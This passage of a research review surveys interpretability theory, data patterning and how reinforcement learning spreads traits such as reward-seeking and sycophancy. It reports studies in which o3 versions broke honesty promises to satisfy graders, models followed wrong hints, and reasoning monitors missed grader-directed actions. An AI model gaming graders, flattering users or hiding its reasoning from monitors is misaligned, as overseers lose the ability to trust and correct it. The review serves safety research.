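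- Up to step 6,500, it learned common longer phrases and began to use the position of each fragment.
- Up to step 8,500, it formed attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that look back one place.
- Up to step 17,000, it formed induction heads, which complete the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence.
- In the last stage, they found no significant change.

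This approach, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms during training instead of examining only the finished network. It could alert overseers to a change even if they didn't know what kind to test for, but they would still have to work out what had changed.

A second model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. In its third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. This decline did not show up in the average loss, though the coefficient fell sharply at the same time. Overseers would want to know about a change like that. But Hoogland and colleagues found only that the changes coincided, and they leave to future work whether one causes the other. They also chose their measures of behaviour with these models in mind, so the match between stages and behaviour is less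 impressive than a prediction made in advance would be.

### How components respond to data

The coefficient is a single number for a whole model. To connect particular data with particular components, the Timaeus researchers borrowed susceptibility from physics, where it measures, for example, how strongly a material magnetises in a magnetic field. In a network, it measures how much some property would change if one training example counted slightly more.

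Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate susceptibilities without retraining the network. They sample nearby weight settings, as before, and check whether the settings that do well on the example also have more of the property. The formula is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the property, ℓ is the loss on that example and L is the average loss. If φ tends to be high where ℓ is low, giving the example more weight will raise φ. For a single attention head, φ is the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary.

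The 3-million-weight model has 16 heads, so each word fragment in its context gets 16 susceptibilities. The second-strongest pattern in these numbers separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others and linked them to text that repeats an earlier sequence. The calculation used no information about induction, but the researchers could recognise the result because they already knew of the circuit.

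Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They clustered 780,000 sets of susceptibilities and identified responses to hundreds of patterns in text, including sentence endings, mathematical notation and code. About half of the clusters matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a model with 70 million weights. This is evidence that at least the matching clusters are not just artefacts of the method.

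### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet reverse this calculation and call the result patterning. If a small change in the data, dh, changes the model's properties by dμ = χ dh, then the smallest data change that produces a chosen effect dμ is dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, the table of susceptibilities. A developer would specify the desired structure and calculate which examples should count for more or less.

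They first tried this on the induction circuit. They trained four copies of the 3-million-weight model at each of four settings, multiplying the influence of text that strongly engages the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4. At 0, induction heads hardly formed. At 4, they formed earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. A model predictably fails to learn a pattern removed from its data, so the more useful result is that they could use susceptibilities to identify which text to remove.

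The bracket task was a harder test. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would make one solution more complex than the other, and added more of them. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on strings like "))((", where a network that checks nesting perfectly scores 1 and one that only counts brackets scores 0. The average score was 0.310 with the original data. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end lowered the average to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding a different set of strings to the original data raised the average to 0.497.

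The two rules give the same answer on every added string, so Wang and Murfet changed how the networks generalised without showing them any example on which the rules disagree. That would be valuable to a developer who can't collect examples of every dangerous situation. However, they meant the second addition to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, and it worked by lowering the coefficient of the nesting solution instead. They suggest that their changes were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones. A developer less able to test the outcome could easily have missed the unintended effect.

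### Patterning a large reward model

In the largest application so far, *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, and these models often favour long or heavily formatted answers over correct ones. Wang and colleagues calculated new weights for 74,508 training pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and retrained the model.

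They tested it on comparisons in which the wrong answer was longer or more formatted. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, about the same as the best gain reported for another published method on a different model. Weighting pairs by length alone did far worse. The same weights also reduced the bias in models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly reduced it in a model from another family.

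As a side effect, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the correct answer was the longer or more formatted one, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Almost all of the gain came from chat, mathematics and safety questions, while code improved by only 0.3 percentage points. The worst damage was on prompts that sound unsafe but deserve an answer, and accuracy on the easiest of these fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang and colleagues could trace much of this damage to a small group of pairs, and they confirmed the explanation with a further experiment. Tracing faults in this way could help overseers even when an intervention goes wrong.

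This experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than the bracket task. Wang and colleagues defined their target using losses on the same benchmark they used to measure success, and they consulted a second benchmark when choosing their settings. They did not specify an internal structure or check that one had formed. The result supports using susceptibilities to choose data, but it provides little evidence about whether structure explains the improvement.

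### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which may never reach the solution that a Bayesian learner would favour. Hoogland concedes this gap and proposes to test the Bayesian idealisation's predictions on networks trained by gradient descent.

Some of the predictions hold. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small networks first approached a general solution with a low coefficient, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The formula predicts this order if the number of training steps is substituted for n. The bracket results are also encouraging, because Wang and Murfet chose data using a Bayesian calculation and then trained by gradient descent.

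But the coefficient also fell during some stages of Hoogland and colleagues' experiments, whereas in the usual Bayesian picture a learner moves to more complex solutions as data accumulates. A fall in complexity at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but the researchers describe a full explanation as an open problem. No one knows which n corresponds to a given training step either, so the figure of 17,600 in the example can't be used to predict when a real model will stop using a shortcut.

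Reinforcement learning widens the gap, because the model's actions affect the data it learns from. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the coefficient to reinforcement learning. They suggest that researchers could vary the reward or the starting situations, much as they vary the dataset in patterning.

### Measuring larger models

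The estimates also become less reliable as models grow. *From Global to Local* (2025) checks them on networks for which theorems give the exact coefficient, but the calculation becomes a bottleneck for some larger networks. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated coefficients for language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, for which no one knows the true values.

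In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared the theory's measurements with an independent analysis of a model's circuits. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, predicts closing brackets. They first used standard interpretability methods to identify 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for this task.

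The standard sampling method failed because it moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained network. A penalty strong enough to prevent this obscured the information the method was supposed to measure. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to weights that kept the predictions almost the same.

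They ranked components at the end of training by coefficient and by how much disabling each one changed the predictions. The two rankings partially agreed, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. They also tracked a simpler measure of curvature over 154 saved versions of the model and compared its changes with changes in a component's effect. The typical correlation was 0.51, but much of this reflected a trend across the whole model.

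Inside the restricted region, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimated coefficient, and the remaining correction was typically about 0.03%. This is awkward for the programme, because the coefficient is promoted partly for capturing features of the loss that ordinary curvature misses. But the result comes from one model on one artificial task, and those features could matter more elsewhere.

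Wang and Murfet also say that estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation. Even for their 3-million-parameter model, they collected only enough estimates for about 4,000 training steps and then reused the data. Because weights can transfer between reward models, a developer could partly get around this problem by doing the calculation on a small model and applying the result to a large one. But most tests that involve a known internal structure still use tiny models, and Wang and Murfet say that the link between their measurements and safety properties needs further study.

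### A theory of data or a theory of learning?

Some critics of learning mechanics think theorists should study data instead. Simon and colleagues reply that the two kinds of theory are complementary. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, an online review of their paper, argued that the theory of learning is now quite sophisticated yet explains little about the best language models, which suggests that most of the complexity lies in the data. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where knowing how a neuron works is necessary for understanding a brain but mainly shows how much of the explanation must lie in the brain's larger organisation.

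The commenter also cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method does better than others across all possible tasks. So if a model generalises well, its training data and its new task must share some structure. The reviewer replied that the theorems apply equally to the learner, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. The reviewer doubted that one theory's failure is a reason to expect another to succeed, and asked why there must be an adequate explanation at all.

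The bracket experiments support the reviewer's point about the learner. Networks with the same architecture and training examples learned different rules depending on their random starting weights and the order of the examples, so the data alone did not determine the rule. Yet a change in the data led all 100 networks to learn the same rule. The local learning coefficient depends on both the architecture and the data.

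The commenter is right that the theory of data is less developed. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks. Developers face the same difficulty when they want honesty in one setting to carry over to another. Patterning can calculate which examples to favour once someone specifies a measurable target, and for brackets the target was easy to define. For honesty, developers would first need a measure that distinguishes an honest model from one that has only learned to tell when people are checking.

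## The case for a theory of which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Theories of training dynamics and of data describe quantities such as sharpness and complexity, which someone still has to connect to traits such as honesty or deception. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, hopes to avoid that step with a theory whose variables are the traits themselves. The theory would explain why reinforcement learning makes a trait such as lying or flattery more or less common.

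In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo announced that its main research would no longer be testing current models for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It now puts a "Science of Scheming" first, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. The new work examines how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks and models' growing awareness of their own situation, shape behaviour. Apollo mainly wants to find out whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

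### A toy model of reward-seeking

The usual test case is reward-seeking, in which a model predicts what its grader will score highly and acts on it. Such a model tends to do well in training whatever the task, but it may behave differently when the grader is absent or mistaken. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, describes a toy model of how reward-seeking could spread.

The simplest version sorts a model's attempts into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. Let p be the share that do, and let g be their average advantage in reward over the others. Training reinforces high-scoring attempts, so p changes at the rate

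dp/dt = k p(1 − p) g,

where k measures how strongly training responds to reward. This is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful variant spreads through a population. Growth is slow while the trait is rare, because training has few examples of it to reinforce, and slow again once few other attempts remain. The odds, p/(1 − p), behave more simply. Dividing the equation by p(1 − p) shows that the logarithm of the odds rises at the constant rate kg.

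Suppose a trait starts in 0.1% of attempts and its log-odds rise by 0.1 per step. The log-odds start at ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9, and reach zero when half of all attempts have the trait, which takes about 69 steps.

| Training step | Share of attempts with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 1% |
| 47 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 91 | 90% |
| 115 | 99% |

Someone who inspected 100 attempts at step 20 would have about an even chance of seeing no reward-seeking, although it would dominate 50 steps later. A larger sample would give much earlier warning. An overseer who inspected 10,000 attempts at the start and another 10,000 at step 20 would expect to find about 10 cases in the first sample and 73 in the second. The odds would have risen by a factor of 7.4, whose logarithm is 2.0, so the log-odds would be rising by about 0.1 per step and reward-seeking should reach half of attempts near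 step 69. Because the first count is so small, sampling error alone means the forecast could range from about step 57 to step 94. Even so, it would justify a closer look while the trait is still below 1%.

The overseer could also compare the rewards. Suppose reward-seeking attempts score better only on tasks with faulty graders. Repairing half of those graders would roughly halve g, so the trait would take about 138 steps to appear in half of all attempts. Repairing all of them would remove the trait's advantage.

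### Skill gap, learnability and transfer

These forecasts assume that the advantage, which *Physics of RL* calls a skill gap, stays fixed. In that post, the gap changes during training. A model can do a task by reward-seeking, which means thinking about the grader, or by using a local skill, a habit suited to that type of task. It gets better at whichever it practises, and learnability is the speed of that improvement. On a single type of task, reward-seeking can win because the model starts out better at it and improves too slowly at the local skill to close the gap. Reward-seeking can also win without a head start if the model gets better at it very quickly.

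The trait can stop spreading early if the gap closes. Suppose the log-odds of reward-seeking initially rise by 0.1 per step, and this rate decays exponentially, with a time constant of 40 steps, as the local skill improves. The log-odds then rise by a total of 0.1 × 40 = 4, from −6.9 to −2.9, and reward-seeking levels off at about 5% of attempts.

Transfer between environments could change that outcome. An environment is a type of training task together with its grader. A trick for debugging code may be useless in a chemistry problem, but both tasks have a grader, so the habit of thinking about graders may carry over. Suppose each environment passes on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other environment, while local skills don't transfer. With 11 environments, each receives its own push plus a tenth of the push from each of the other ten, which doubles the total. If each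 environment gets as much training as before, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise by 8 instead of 4, and reward-seeking reaches about 75%.

The main prediction of *Physics of RL* is that more varied training favours reward-seeking. In the post's simulations, making reward-seeking rarer at the start could delay its takeover, but it always took over once there were enough environments. The number of environments needed followed a roughly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, much like a scaling law. The result holds if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

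Both conditions could fail. One commenter thought that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find and learn. Another wanted the model to include the effort of learning a skill, since reward-seeking that depends on local skill in every environment might not be worth acquiring. The post's author also calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that all attempts fall into two classes and that getting better at a task the ordinary way doesn't help reward-seeking attempts. The author thinks existing large training runs are too complicated for testing such assumptions one by one, and proposes building small language models with a known skill gap and a raised starting rate of reward-seeking, training them on single environments and then on several, and checking whether the curves match.

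### Measuring selection during training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take a different route and derive an equation for trait changes that needs hardly any assumptions about learning. Let s be the amount of a trait in an attempt, for example 1 if the model flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that attempt. After the step, the average of the trait is the old average of ωs. The factors ω average to 1, so the change in the trait is

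ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

George Price published this equation for biological evolution in 1970. In reinforcement learning, it means a trait spreads if the attempts that show it tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait helped them succeed. Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads without being a target of the reward.

The equation also accounts for the log-odds rule. For a yes-or-no trait, one step raises the log-odds by ln(ω₁/ω₀), where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for attempts with and without the trait. A rise of 0.1 means that ω₁ is about 10.5% larger than ω₀. This increases the frequency of a trait found in 0.1% of attempts by only about 0.01 percentage points, but that of a trait found in half of them by 2.5 points.

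To test the equation on a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that "another person" had suggested one of the four answers, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of hints that were right varied across five training conditions, from 10% to 90%. They then measured sycophancy as how much changing a wrong hint shifted the model's answers towards the new hint.

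Over 100 training steps, the sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the directly measured change in sycophancy. When training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The skill gap plausibly explains this. If a model can solve 40% of the problems itself, copying hints that are right 50% of the time raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points, while copying hints that are right 25% of the time lowers it by 15. A developer who knew the model's own accuracy and the hints' accuracy could have predicted the direction of the change before training.

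The equation alone does not make that prediction, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after a step. The covariance therefore explains a change that has already happened. To forecast a change, a developer also has to assume how reward determines ω, as the replicator equation does with its fixed advantage. The equation is still a useful check during the run, because it shows which attempts are increasing a trait.

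Selection also depends on which traits appear in the model's attempts. If no attempt shows a trait, ω has nothing to act on and the trait's share stays at zero, even if it would have earned a high reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* draws attention to exploration because only motivations the model tries out can be rewarded. A developer might therefore do more for honesty by making honest strategies common before reinforcement learning begins than by adjusting the reward later.

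### Trait Selection Decomposition

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research announced another framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a formal way to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers currently argue about these pressures mostly in words. If one expects longer tasks to encourage deception and another doubts it, they have no shared quantity to settle the disagreement. The team reports that it verified the framework across training pipelines and models. Apollo's paper argues more broadly that developers must identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to address their root cause.

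Such a framework could help a developer during a training run, when a measured pressure towards dishonesty could prompt them to stop and look for the tasks responsible. It could also help them forecast, before a run, which traits will spread. *Physics of RL* offers only a qualitative forecast, that more varied training favours reward-seeking. To predict the size of the effect in a particular model, a developer would need to know how common the trait is at the start, how much extra reward it earns and how much it transfers between environments. They could estimate the first two by sampling attempts from the model before training. Transfer is harder to estimate because it only shows up once training has begun, so the developer would have to measure it in smaller pilot runs and hope that it stays similar at full scale.

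The prediction about variety is also hard to act on. Developers train on varied tasks to make models generally capable, and few would train on a narrower range of tasks to avoid a trait they had not yet seen. Fixing the graders is more realistic, because it reduces the advantage of reward-seeking while keeping the tasks varied.

### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

The most detailed evidence that reinforcement learning spreads reward-seeking comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

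The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. They measured how reward-seeking the model is by how much the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference. They trained the beliefs about preferences into the model instead of stating them in its prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

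The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows the share of about 300 attempts in which it did so.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
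|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late version broke its promise in roughly 87% of attempts before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion changed little, and nearly all of the effect came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this was because every document mentioned honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

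A second experiment used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to write text in double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided more strongly with the grader against users or developers, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the models' sensitivity changed comparatively little over training. This suggests that training made o3 more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to stated preferences in general.

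The researchers also checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In the ordinary version, the documents shifted behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward, the shift was 86 points.

These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning selects for reward-seeking, but they come from one training run. They don't test the prediction about variety, because the researchers did not compare runs with different numbers of environments. They are also weak evidence of how the released o3 behaves, since the versions tested had no safety training. Reward-seeking also doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. *Physics of RL* points out that a reward-seeker might behave perfectly well in an unfamiliar situation if it asked itself what a good grader would reward there.

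Still, the finding is a reason for caution about training against bad behaviour, which is the usual remedy. A reward-seeker might learn only that this particular grader penalises this particular act. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

### The attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3

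In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The data and code are public, so others can check whether the method or the model was responsible.

A failed replication on a different model is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning produces a strong reward-seeker, but it does not refute the o3 result. The toy model allows for such differences because it assumes a model intelligent enough to reason about its grader and a reward the model can infer, and because the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. With a pressure of 0.1 per step, a trait that starts in one attempt in a thousand reaches half of all attempts after 69 steps, while a trait that starts in one attempt in a million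 reaches only 0.1%, which most tests would miss. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores the same dependence, which the research group calls a rich-get-richer effect.

Reinforcement learning did change a related trait in Olmo 3. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of it roughly doubled how often a version with 32 billion weights mentioned that it might be in a test. This trait had risen sharply earlier, when the model learned from example answers, then collapsed when it learned from pairs of answers with one marked as preferable. Earlier training might also have made reward-seeking rare in Olmo 3 before reinforcement learning began, though nobody has shown this.

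A flexible theory can fit either outcome after the fact. If o3 had shown no effect, the theory's defenders could have said that the trait started too rare or that the skill gap closed too soon. Olmo 3 would allow a stricter test, because anyone can sample its published versions. Researchers could estimate the trait's starting share and advantage from an early version, publish a forecast, and then compare the forecast with later versions.

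### Traits that nobody has named

All these methods require someone to choose a trait first. Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy because they had designed the hints to encourage it, and Højmark and colleagues chose which beliefs to implant. An unexpected trait could spread through the same run without appearing in either measurement.

Reward-seeking may be the wrong trait to single out. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several motivations that would all do equally well in training. One model might want high scores for their own sake, and another might want them so that its developers leave its goals alone. If both produce the same attempts, they earn the same reward, so ω₁ equals ω₀ and training does not change the ratio between the two motivations. An overseer who measured every reward in the run could not tell which motivation had become common. Yet models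 with these motivations could behave very differently once they believed that no one could modify them.

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that researchers' whole vocabulary for model behaviour hinders them. He proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, computations inside a model that influence its actions, because these terms might match what training reinforces. Training rewards actions directly and affects motivations only through them. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) finds the *Physics of RL* framework helpful for separating the two, but calls for humility about predicting how interventions will affect motivations.

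Even a trait with a name can be hard to count. A classifier might catch every reward-seeking attempt but also flag 1% of the others. In the 69-step example, the share it flagged would be 1.1% at the start and 2.0% at step 23. The reported figure would not quite double, although the trait had grown tenfold.

Missed cases do less damage if the classifier misses them at a steady rate. A classifier that always catches a fifth of reward-seeking attempts will underestimate how common the trait is, but it will still measure the growth rate correctly while the trait is rare. Missed cases are more dangerous when the trait becomes harder to detect as it spreads. If the classifier's success rate falls to a tenth of its original value over those 23 steps, the reported share stays flat even though the trait has become ten times as common.

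A classifier that reads a model's written reasoning could fail in this way. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 and found reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action with no mention of a grader. Their method avoids this by comparing behaviour, but it requires fine-tuning two copies of the model for each pair of opposing beliefs.

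Probes that read a network's internal activity would not depend on what the model writes. But training can change how the network represents a trait, and a probe fitted at the start may then measure something else. The full Price equation has a second term for such changes, which is zero when the trait depends only on the text of the prompt and answer. Soubki and colleagues kept this term at zero for internal traits by freezing the part of the network that their measurement used and training only the later layers. A developer who trains the whole network would have to keep refitting the probe during the run, using examples in which the model was known to have the trait.

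## The case for explanations that machines check and people need not grasp

Theorists of training, data and trait selection all hope to produce something that people can read. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman and colleagues, drops this requirement for explanations of individual networks. Researchers at the centre, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, want to explain networks to catch dangerous behaviour, but they expect the structure inside a network to be far too complex for anyone to understand fully. An explanation might be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read. They would write it in a formal language for an algorithm to use in estimating how often the network fails.

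### Failures too rare to find by testing

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion. If it answers a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day. But a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, and a tester would need about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Neyman and colleagues give an example of how structure could help. Suppose a classifier labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this, but estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million. This shortcut depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be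 one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

### Heuristic explanations

A heuristic explanation supports an estimate derived from a network's weights under stated assumptions, usually about independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise, then revising the estimate.

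Suppose a small circuit has three random input bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃. One gate outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, a second gate outputs 1 if x₁ and x₃ are both 1, and the circuit outputs 1 if both gates do. Each gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. But both gates use x₁, and accounting for this raises the estimate to 1/8, which is exact. An explanation of a large network would have to include a great many dependencies like this one.

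Sampling relies on a different assumption, that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The centre's researchers call an estimate "mechanistic" if it never relies on this assumption, though they have no formal definition. Suppose a network takes n input bits and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, while the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 observed outputs and keep the average of 0 for the rest, giving 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the others. This answer is less perverse than it looks, because a model that behaves well only on the inputs testers try would mislead the sampler.

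The centre's guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. If a sampler estimates a network's average output by running it N times, its expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output. According to the principle, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same computing time, given an explanation roughly no longer than the network. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the full conjecture judges the estimator on randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version also requires that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. Neyman and colleagues hope that an estimator that matches sampling in every case would far outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

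Christiano, who has returned to lead the centre, describes two bets behind this programme in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found. Dunbar and Aaronson suggest a family of random networks for testing a formal version of the first bet in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour by training. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not.

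### Estimating outputs from the weights

The centre's researchers first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reported that methods using the weights beat ordinary sampling, but that deliberately sampling inputs likely to trigger the output worked best. In 2025 the team moved to simpler problems and found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling, for example at estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

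Their main result on networks is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper studies fully connected networks with random, untrained weights. The task is to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve.

The calculation starts with the first layer. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and in this setup the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a variance σ² of about 2. The neuron then replaces negative totals with zero. A standard formula gives the average result as σ/√(2π), or about 0.56, without running the network on any input. The algorithm also calculates how the neurons' outputs vary and correlate, and passes these statistics to the next layer.

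In later layers the totals only approximately follow bell curves. The algorithm corrects for this with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the variance. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a perfect bell curve, so they measure departures from it. When the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a demanding enough accuracy target, their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, but the experiments mostly used the standard rule of replacing negatives with zero.

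They tested the method on networks up to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and compared its results with averages from about 17 billion samples. At a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code.

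The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the final step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 only when a total exceeded 3. Their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples have about a 1% chance of including such an event, so sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

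### Deeper networks and trained ones

Depth is a serious problem for the method. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to improve on it in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and variants of sampling tended to do best. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers widened the networks to 1,024 neurons and halved the depth to make cumulant-based methods more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

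*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's digest of the published entries, reports that the advantage of the centre's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. Cumulants did better on the new networks in the second phase. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo described using cumulants to reach about tenth place in that phase. Changing the networks to suit the method is reasonable in a contest meant to develop it, but the first phase better shows how well it works on deep networks.

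The squared error of sampling with N samples is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. A stronger conjecture than the matching sampling principle was that some mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by keeping the corresponding sum finite. In the newest work on this conjecture, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported methods that do this for several problems, including random logical formulas. They also reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the general conjecture with a counterexample. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to do as well as sampling.

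None of this yet tests the main idea, that an explanation of a trained network can make estimates accurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* acknowledges that the estimator needs no explanation for a random network, because such a network has no learned structure to point out. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants can become important, and the algorithm would have to be told which ones to track. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, and the researchers expect it to be much harder.

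Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are still far from explaining even small trained networks. The centre's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, each with fewer than 1,500 weights. The largest they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and they would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on one with 432. Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

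### Compact proofs

A proof would give an overseer more certainty than an estimate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. It compares 102 proof strategies, which draw on different amounts of knowledge about how the networks work.

The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list, which is about 16.8 million lists for four numbers with 64 possible values each. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and then copies it. The verifier then needs far fewer cases to check how reliably the network attends more to larger numbers and how accurately it copies them. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding of the network gave shorter proofs, and that the guaranteed accuracy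 was closer to the true accuracy when the interpretation was more faithful to the network.

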